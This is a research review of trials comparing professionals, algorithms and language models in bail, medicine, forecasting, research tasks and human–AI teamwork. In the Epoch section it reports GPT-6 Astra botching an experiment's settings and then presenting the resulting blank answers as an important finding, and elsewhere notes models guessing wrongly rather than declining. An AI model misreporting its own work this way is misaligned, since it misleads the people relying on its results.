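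### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines how judges in New York City decided whether defendants would wait for trial in jail or at home. At the time, state law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the decision was unusually close to a pure prediction. The researchers trained an algorithm on records of past cases and tested whether it would have made better decisions than the judges.

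The comparison is difficult because a court learns whether a defendant would have appeared only if the judge released him. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 80, of whom 16 (20%) miss their hearing, and jails the other 20 because of how they behaved in the courtroom. The algorithm uses only the files, so it estimates a 20% risk for the jailed defendants too. If the judge read them correctly, their risk might be 60%. An analyst who used the algorithm's estimate in place of the unknown outcomes would be assuming that the judge had noticed nothing useful, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

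Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since cases were assigned to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The court knows what the remaining 80 did, so the researchers can compare their record with that of the strict judge's 80. The method can only test jailing more people, because nobody knows how the defendants whom even lenient judges jailed would have behaved if released.

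The algorithm chose better than the judges. In one simulation of a new policy, it cut crime, which in the main analysis meant failing to appear, by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed. It could instead cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures are less certain than the basic finding because they require estimates for some of the missing outcomes. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. A model that imitated the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, as happened with the Illinois grades. This suggests that much of what judges picked up in the courtroom was noise.

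A city can use the algorithm's ranking of defendants to reduce either missed hearings or the number of people in jail, and choosing between them is a value judgement. Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some of these and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities, but someone had to name each aim before they could test it. The gains are also hypothetical, since a judge who sees a risk score can override it.

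### A language model and physicians

Meehl's formulas needed a person to reduce each case to a few numbers, but a language model can read the notes themselves. In Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the main test used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's model o1 and two experienced physicians each suggested diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, working from the text available at that point. Two other physicians graded the suggestions without knowing which came from the model. The numbers of patients for whom each gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one were:

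| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The blinding worked well. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. But the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. Two physicians are a small sample of the profession, and the model's lead was statistically significant only at the first two points.

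The model's advantage was largest at triage, when the record was shortest, and had almost vanished against the better physician by admission. If the advantage came from reading more than a doctor can, it should have grown as the record got longer, so, as with the older formulas, it needs some other explanation. Long charts may still cause problems for doctors on a crowded shift, since neither physician was working through one.

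In the same paper, Brodeur and colleagues report several tests on written cases, mostly with an early version of o1. Its results were uneven:

- On 143 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78% of the time.
- On 20 teaching cases, it got a perfect score for presenting its reasoning in 78 of 80 attempts, against 28 of 80 for senior physicians. It was not significantly better at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.
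- On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%. Physicians using their ordinary resources had scored 34% in an earlier study.
- On six unpublished diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and physicians 74%, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

In a further comparison, the models estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The 553 practitioners who had answered the same questions varied much more in their estimates than the models did. The same kind of inconsistency made Meehl's clinicians much less accurate.

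Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier version of the work a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. "Superhuman" is fair for some of these written tasks but misleading for medicine. The physicians in the emergency test read a record and never saw the patient, so they had little chance to use facts that a record leaves out. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, makes this point in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* At the bedside he can examine patients and "hear the hesitation in their voices". He thinks models are good at integrating information that a physician has already gathered, but poor at much of the gathering.

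Meehl's results are a reason to be cautious about that defence, because clinicians who could draw on interviews still didn't outperform formulas that didn't use them. But someone still has to examine the patient to create the record. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home, and the test didn't score those decisions.

The totals also can't show how well a physician and the model would do together. At triage, o1 was right for 51 of the 76 patients and the better physician for 42. Both must have been right for at least 17 patients, since 51 + 42 − 76 = 17, and they may both have been right for as many as 42. If the overlap was 17, one or the other was right for every patient, and a team that always chose correctly between their answers would score 76. If it was 42, the physician was right only where the model was too, and the same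 team would score 51. The overlap could also be anywhere in between, so working out what the physician could add requires their answers for each patient. Finding out whether she would add it in practice takes a trial in which doctors use the model.

### Forecasts of events nobody knows yet

A published medical case may have been in a model's training data. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this and found no significant drop in the model's performance on journal cases published after its training data ended. Questions about the future avoid this problem if the model's answers predate the event. They also largely avoid selective labels, because an election, for example, has a result whether or not anyone predicted it.

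In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published a comparison of language models and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It scored forecasts by squared error, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A forecaster who always gave the outcome that occurred a 72% probability would roughly match the superforecasters' score, and one who always gave it 68% would roughly match GPT-4.5's.

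Superforecasters were still modestly ahead of models in 2025. But models had been improving steadily, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the 2025 result is poor evidence that people lead today. Superforecasters are also a selected group, so their lead is not evidence that an ordinary professional would beat a model.

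### Where AI alone falls short

In all these comparisons, someone else had already chosen the question and gathered the material. AI looks weaker when it has to do more of the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met the group's standard for its employees on any task. On average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

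An earlier round in October had a similar design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, about the same background a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help. The two leading models averaged 65%.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error GPT-6 Astra made in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their limit on text so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The conclusion of such a report would be worthless even if every calculation in it were correct. A competent researcher would probably have wondered why so many answers were blank.

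A model that scores 65% may leave more than 35% of the work to be done, because the points it misses may be the hard ones, and someone has to find its mistakes before fixing them. But the finding that no model passed any task makes AI seem less capable than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the tasks AI can do leaves the ones it can't. The standard is also one organisation's own, and a new employee with a single attempt and no feedback might not meet it either.

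The Remote Labor Index is a broader test in which AI agents attempt freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with the work a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of the next best model in that update. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so the present figure is probably higher. Even so, an agent that fails on more than four projects in five is far from ready to work alone, and these results support the premise about AI better than the medical comparisons do. But Epoch's test and the index both measure only how well an AI carries out a project that a person chose, so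 they don't bear on Moor's case for people setting the goals.

AI alone can also fail by answering when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

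The firm did not measure how often people guess, so these figures can't show that people are better at admitting ignorance. They also don't include how many questions each model can answer correctly. The rate of wrong guesses still matters. For example, two models might each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, it gets about 24 wrong, and about 72% of its answers are right. If the second gives wrong answers to only 4% of the rest, it gets about two wrong, and about 97% of its answers are right. A person using the second model knows she still has to look up the 38 unanswered questions, but with the first she has to check all 84 answers to find the 24 that are wrong.

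## Reviews that pool many experiments on people working with AI

Experiments that pair people with an AI have produced conflicting results. In a meta-analysis, researchers pool many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for reasons the results differ.

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many tested several conditions or scored performance in several ways, so the 106 experiments produced 370 results, or effect sizes.

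### The average result

Some experiments scored accuracy and others scored errors or quality. To put them all on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = J · (M_T − M_B) / S

Here M_T is the average score of people working with the AI, M_B is the average score they are compared with, and S is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. For augmentation, M_B is the score of people alone. For complementarity, it is the score of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better on average. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

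The average effect was −0.23 for complementarity (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and +0.64 for augmentation (0.53 to 0.74). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about six points higher than people alone, but about two points lower than the better of people alone or AI alone.

The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour experiments in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for complementarity, and a bias towards positive results would not explain its negative average.

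The results varied widely around these averages. After allowing for chance, the estimated standard deviation of the complementarity effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten are positive. Of the 315 raw results that measured accuracy in decision tasks, 140 were positive, a similar share. So a particular hospital can't conclude from the average that its doctors and its AI will do worse together.

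### Who was better to begin with

The results depended heavily on who was better alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, they found these averages:

| Better alone | Number of results | Complementarity (g) | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | −0.53 | +0.73 |
| People | 121 | +0.39 | +0.39 |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to defer to it. They use this to explain why people with AI did worse than the AI alone on the fake hotel reviews but better than either alone on the bird images.

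We can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's in each task if we assume that their errors were unrelated to the AI's and that they never changed an answer on which they and the AI agreed. In the bird task, they would have disagreed with the AI about 36% of the time and picked the right answer in 86% of those cases, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. In the hotel review task, they would have disagreed about 48% of the time and picked the right answer in 60% of those cases, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI.

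These estimates fit the explanation, but part of the contrast in the table is arithmetic. When people alone outperform the AI alone, complementarity is the same as augmentation, because they only have to beat their own score. When the AI alone outperforms people, they have to improve enough to overtake it. People gained more in those experiments but closed only a little over half of the gap. They might have fallen short even if they judged advice equally well in both groups of experiments. Still, the gain on the birds must have taken some skill, because people who followed a less accurate AI at random would have done worse than they did alone.

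### Decisions, drafts and divided work

Most of the experiments asked people to make decisions, either by choosing from a set of options or by giving a number. Complementarity averaged −0.27 in these tasks and +0.19 in creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but there were only 34 results for creation tasks, and their average could be positive by chance (the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48).

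Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that creative work often includes routine parts that an AI can fill in, such as the standard passages of a document. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer and the person then chose. They think it would be better to give each the parts it does best. Only three of the 106 experiments fixed such a division in advance:

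| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing physiotherapy patients | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In the first, therapists gave feedback on the patient features the AI had analysed, and the AI then assessed each patient. In the second, the AI kept the images it estimated it was more likely than the person to get right and passed the rest to the person. In the third, the AI drafted a summary and a person edited it.

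The first two experiments achieved complementarity even though the AI alone did better than people alone. But in one the AI made the final assessment, and in the other it decided which images the person would see. This weakens the argument that complementarity is a reason to leave decisions with people, because the division of labour that scores best may give them less control. Three experiments are too few to establish a pattern, though.

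### Whether people had a chance to learn

Someone who has just started using an AI doesn't know when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants usually had no chance to learn this. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the 74 gave feedback on whether an answer was right.

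The first version of the reanalysis appeared in December 2025. The revised version of August 2026 gives these averages for complementarity:

| What people received | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

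The first two rows cover all the studies, with or without AI explanations. Among the studies with explanations, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60, and Berger and colleagues estimated a 97% probability that the true difference is positive. Feedback made no clear difference in studies where the AI gave no explanations.

They suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because a fluent reason for calling a hotel review fake may persuade someone even if it is a bad one. Someone who then learns that the review was genuine can trust that sort of reason less next time. It would also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations, since most of the people who received them got no feedback.

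However, the evidence for the combination is thin. It consists of 24 results, and the interval for the combined average includes zero. Only four of the ten papers with feedback tested explanations. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have done better for some other reason. Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This makes other explanations less likely, but only an experiment that assigns feedback at random could show whether feedback caused the difference.

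Their result could also be an underestimate. Most studies report one average over the whole session, which mixes people's first attempts with later ones made after some practice. Berger and colleagues obtained case-by-case records for three studies and found that people learned to side with a better AI only when they had useful signals to learn from.

Feedback is harder to get at work than in a laboratory. A judge never finds out whether a defendant she jailed would have come to court, and a radiologist may wait months to learn what a shadow on a scan was. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning. All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings, so they can't show how much people learn about an AI over a year of using it. According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), it is also unclear whether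 the findings apply to language models, though a chatbot might make personal feedback easier to give.

### Clinicians with language models

The argument about information overload seems strongest in medicine, but there are few experiments to pool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. The studies measured different things, so each average combines results from two or three studies.

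For diagnosis and the interpretation of tests, two studies gave a risk ratio of 1.59, meaning that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one. The 95% interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is so wide that it gives almost no information. If unaided clinicians were right half the time, the estimate would imply about 80% accuracy with the model, but the interval would run from 4% to 1,637%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%.

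In two other studies that scored diagnosis and treatment together, clinicians with a model did 4.9 percentage points better, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.1. The average gain is significant, but Wang and colleagues calculated that the result in a new setting would probably fall between 32 points worse and 41 points better. Three studies of time found no overall saving. The quality of clinical documents improved, but rates of factual error were still about 26% to 36%, and these errors could easily cancel out the benefit.

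Clinicians using a model did not consistently outperform the model alone in the studies that tested both. There are more studies of older kinds of medical AI. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, described in an abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), found that AI can improve clinicians' performance.

Adding more studies to a review won't help much if they measure different things. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, found that most concerned interpreting diagnostic tests, fewer concerned treatment decisions, and researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. Reviewers can use Hedges' g to put time saved and cancers found on the same scale, but that doesn't make them equally valuable.

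### Rare errors and other things an average leaves out

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 meta-analysis, one referee similarly objects that hospitals and courts keep people involved because of rare, serious errors, which an average score hides.

For example, an AI alone might misread 20 of 1,000 scans, five of them dangerously, while a doctor with the AI misreads 30, one of them dangerously. The AI alone is more accurate, at 98% against 97%. But comparing the harm requires a value judgement about how much worse a dangerous error is than a minor one. If it is 20 times as bad, the AI's errors are equivalent to 115 minor ones and the pair's to 49.

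Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and added a passage recommending measures that account for how serious different errors are. But the referee offered no evidence that people catch the rare errors, and catching them could be hard. If an AI gets one scan in 1,000 wrong, a doctor who catches that error but wrongly overrules 1% of the correct readings removes one mistake and adds about ten.

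Another referee doubted that augmentation should count as a kind of synergy, since Google and PowerPoint also help people do better than they would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had called it "weak synergy" and renamed it. A third referee pointed out that better performance may conflict with human values, giving the example that the climate improved during the Covid-19 shutdowns, although confining people is not always a desirable way to improve it. A meta-analysis can't detect such a conflict because it relies on the measures the experiments used.

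### Would a stronger AI improve the average?

If the tasks stay the same, a stronger AI should make average complementarity worse, because it will be better than people at more of the tasks, and the pair usually falls short on those. The AI alone did better than people alone in 67% of the results from 2024. If that share rose to 90% and the average for each group of results stayed the same, the overall average would fall from −0.23 to about −0.44.

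The 2024 data showed the opposite trend, with average complementarity rising from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, +0.01 for 2022 and +0.11 for the first half of 2023. It was also higher with deep learning (−0.02) than with simpler models (−0.59). But these comparisons don't hold the task constant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments in which people and AI complement each other.

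Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that generative AI suits collaboration better than earlier systems because people can draft, edit and rework something with it. She and her colleagues tested this in a 2026 meta-analysis that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 one. Average complementarity was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Average augmentation was +0.53. The intervals for both measures overlap with those from 2024, so there is no clear sign that the averages have improved or worsened.

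AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. In a small check, an AI from a different company found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size in the figures extracted from 30 papers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so most of the experiments probably used models much less capable than the best of late 2026.

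A trial with a more recent model fits the prediction. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of difficult kidney cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. With AI, the clinicians closed about half the gap between their unaided accuracy and GPT-5's, much like people in the older experiments.

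There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they did better than they had on their own even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. But when Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench, the dataset that Serina Chang, Ashton Anderson and Jake Hofman published in 2025, they found that GPT-4o alone outperformed people working with it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* extends the same 2025 work, so even for a single model, whether people and AI together outperform the AI alone may depend on the method of analysis.

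Augmentation is more likely to grow as AI improves, because better advice helps people more if they follow enough of it. Complementarity could also grow where people know something the AI doesn't, or where they and the AI divide the work well. In their 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues found better complementarity when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was again a comparison across studies.

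Future averages will also depend on which tasks researchers choose. If they choose harder tasks as AI improves, people working alone may still outperform AI on many of them, and the published average could rise even while AI overtakes people on all the old tasks. The 2024 analysis also had to leave out any task that people or an AI could not do alone, because the method required a score for each working alone. Working together may help most on those excluded tasks.

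## Trials of professionals working with language models

Individual trials show more about how doctors or researchers used a model's answers than an average over many experiments does. Several trials have tested professionals on tasks close to their normal work, but only some of them also scored the AI alone, which is necessary to test for complementarity.

### GPT-4 and difficult diagnoses

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 American physicians recruited in late 2023. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4, and all 50 could use ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

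For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing the physician's group. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 points better than the physicians without it (2 to 30).

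So the physicians with GPT-4 fell far short of complementarity and showed no clear augmentation either. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, however, that the interval doesn't rule out a modest gain. The score for GPT-4 alone is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from three attempts at the same six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The marking scheme also rewards long lists of evidence, which a chatbot produces in seconds and a physician with about ten minutes per case may cut short.

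One possible explanation for the lack of improvement is that the physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot. More than a quarter of them had used one only once or never. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined the chat logs from two physician trials to see how much of each case the model received. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it, some wrote a summary and some typed short, search-style queries. No approach was associated with higher scores. Physicians chose their own approach, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 simply received too little information about the cases. The physicians may have read good answers and rejected them, but Goh and colleagues' trial did not test that.

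### A second trial with a better result

Goh and colleagues' second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), used the same model with 92 physicians, who had to decide how to manage a patient's care. The paper gives the example of a scan that happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the lung, which could well be cancer. An immediate biopsy may be right if the patient is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be enough if the patient has little time to live. The physicians answered questions on five cases and received the facts in stages, as they would on a ward.

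Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. This is augmentation without complementarity, because GPT-4 improved physicians' scores but physicians with GPT-4 did not outscore GPT-4 alone. However, the comparison with GPT-4 alone is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points in either direction.

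The researchers suggest that consulting GPT-4 worked partly as a "time out" in which physicians thought harder about the patient's circumstances. Physicians with GPT-4 did spend about two minutes longer on each case, but the gain was still 5.4 points after allowing for time. Answer length explains more of the gain. Graders gave points for correct statements and took none away for wrong ones, so writing more could hardly lower a score. After allowing for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). In a separate check, about the same share of answers in each group could have caused severe harm, so the longer answers don't seem to have been more dangerous.

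In the second trial, physicians gained 12.1 points on diagnostic questions, about twice their gain on management decisions, so the difference between the trials can't be explained by GPT-4 helping with treatment choices but not with diagnoses. The results may differ because physicians who score 36% have more room to improve than physicians who score 74%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, adds the available information, the scoring and the way physicians interacted with the model as possible reasons, but the two trials aren't enough to tell these reasons apart. Chance may also account for much of the difference, since the two confidence intervals overlap between 2.7 and 8 points.

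Marking a physician's management decision also involves value judgements, because the experts who write the marking scheme have to decide how much credit to give for asking what the patient wants.

### Rare diseases and confident mistakes

Patients with rare diseases wait an average of 6.2 years for a diagnosis, partly because few doctors know the diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues built RaDaR, a fairly small model that suggests a short list of possible diagnoses (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 2026). They tested it with 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 of the physicians finished. Each physician diagnosed five cases from their own specialty.

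Without help, both groups were right in about one case in eight. Physicians who could search the internet were right in 28.0% of cases, and those who had both the internet and RaDaR were right in 49.4%, a difference of 21.4 points (11.2 to 31.7). Using RaDaR did not take significantly longer.

This is strong evidence of augmentation, but the trial had no AI-alone condition, so it can't test complementarity. In separate tests on records from four hospitals, RaDaR's accuracy ranged from 48% to 84%. Those tests used other patients and counted an answer as right if the disease appeared anywhere in a list of five, so they don't show how RaDaR alone would have scored in the trial.

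RaDaR had a cost as well. Among the wrong diagnoses, physicians reported high confidence in 65.9% of those made with RaDaR and 27.1% of those made without it. That works out as follows:

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 180 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 144 | 91 |
| Wrong diagnoses made with high confidence | 39 | 60 |

Physicians with RaDaR made far fewer mistakes, but they were more confident in the ones they made. A confident doctor may start the wrong treatment instead of sending the patient to a specialist, as she might if she knew she was guessing. The trial used written cases, so it can't show what physicians would do next, which would determine whether patients were better off overall.

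Other evidence suggests that models help doctors most in areas they know little about. In a 2026 stroke study, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, support from a model raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists, but expert specialists did not improve significantly. In the rare-disease trial, the benefit did not vary significantly with years of experience, perhaps because few doctors have much experience of these diseases.

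### A formula, a model and a person

The clearest case of complementarity comes from a classroom game, and the players weren't working managers. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, asked 69 participants to decide how much of a product to order in each period. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much means paying to store the surplus. In the full version, three parties handled each order in turn:

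1. A formula estimated demand from past sales and calculated an order.
2. A language model read the formula's suggestion, the product description and the dates, then proposed its own order and gave reasons.
3. A person saw both suggestions and the reasons, and made the final decision.

Each participant played up to three products, each under a different arrangement, in a random order. The researchers also ran the formula and the model without a person. Higher scores mean more profit:

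| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula, then person | 0.466 |
| Formula, then model | 0.482 |
| Formula, then model, then person | 0.534 |
| Formula, then model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

To estimate complementarity, Baek and colleagues took the average score of people with the model and subtracted the better of two other averages, that of people without the model and that of the model without people:

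CE = ȳ(H+AI) − max{ȳ(H), y(AI)}.

They did this for each product separately and averaged the results. That gives 0.534 − 0.484 = 0.050, a gain of 10.2% over the better of the two. They then resampled the participants at random 10,000 times to see how much the estimate varied, and found that a true effect of zero was very unlikely. Both the "people alone" and the model had the formula, so the experiment measures what a person and a language model add to each other when both already have one.

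An average gain like this could arise even if no player beat the higher of her own solo score and the AI's. Suppose half the players would score 0.4 alone, the other half would score 0.6, and the AI scores 0.5. If the weaker players copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the players' average rises from 0.5 to 0.55, which is also higher than the AI's score.

Nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so Baek and colleagues couldn't check this player by player. Instead they proved a lower limit on the share of players who really gained. Call the higher of a player's own score and the AI's her benchmark. Suppose 70% of players have a benchmark of 0.5 or less, and 70% score above 0.5 with the model. At least 40% must be in both groups, and all of those beat their benchmark. In symbols, the share of players who gain is at least the largest value of

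F_a(t) − F_b(t)

over all thresholds *t*, where F_a(t) is the share of players whose benchmark is at most *t* and F_b(t) is the share who score at most *t* with the model.

For the three products, this gave at least 60%, 30% and 36% of players. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each comes from comparing groups of only about 20 players, and the method picks the threshold with the largest gap, including any part due to luck.

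The average gain over players' own benchmarks was 0.048 for the first product, −0.012 for the second and 0.022 for the third, and only the first differs clearly from zero. The mean of the three is about 0.019, less than half of the headline 0.050. The benchmark is demanding because it assumes that each player knows in advance whether she or the AI will do better.

The players had no information that the model lacked, but they noticed different things. For instance, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way and so ordered too little. The model sometimes missed this problem, and when it did, players ordered more. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model reasoned in the same way but didn't always make the same mistakes.

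When the model placed the orders instead of the person, who could only offer guidance every four periods, the average score fell to 0.464, about the same as for people without the model. Participants were randomly assigned to the arrangements, so this is good evidence for leaving the final decision with the person in this game. Baek and colleagues warn that a stronger model, or a better way of passing on guidance, could narrow or reverse the gap.

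### Checking published research

In 2024, Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa (not the Brodeur of the emergency-department study) ran a series of one-day events called AI replication games. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to rerun the main analysis of a social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further checks.

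Teams were randomly assigned to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as they liked, or to be "AI-led". AI-led teams had to pass everything to ChatGPT and weren't supposed to read the paper, the code or the data themselves.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes taken by those that did | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
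| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

ChatGPT brought no measurable benefit, and teams that used it freely found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning those that could change a paper's conclusions, as teams without it. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. In the pooled experiments, people who were better than the AI usually gained from its help, but these researchers did not. Their 94% success rate left little room for improvement, but the average team missed 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about, so teams could have found many more.

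Finding a major error may require reading code line by line, and teams with ChatGPT may have done less of that. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues also suggest that researchers in the teams without AI may have tried harder because their professional pride was at stake. The experiment's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study also cannot test complementarity, because people in the "AI-led" teams still wrote the prompts, uploaded the files and often ran the code. The 37% figure is also a poor guide to the present, because the chatbots of 2024 often lost track of long files and needed somebody to run their code, while agents in late 2026 can run and debug code for hours without help. The drop in major errors found may last longer, if it reflects how people read when they have an assistant.

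### New products at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a trial in which 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day between May and July 2024 developing ideas for their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research with someone from the commercial side. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing how each was produced.

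Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. The gain from adding AI to a pair was not statistically significant.

The experiment had no AI-alone condition, so it shows only augmentation. This is a serious gap, because many participants submitted proposals with more than three-quarters of the sentences taken almost unchanged from the AI. The AI might have scored nearly as well by itself, or the participants' knowledge of their business and their choices about what to ask for and what to keep might have been decisive.

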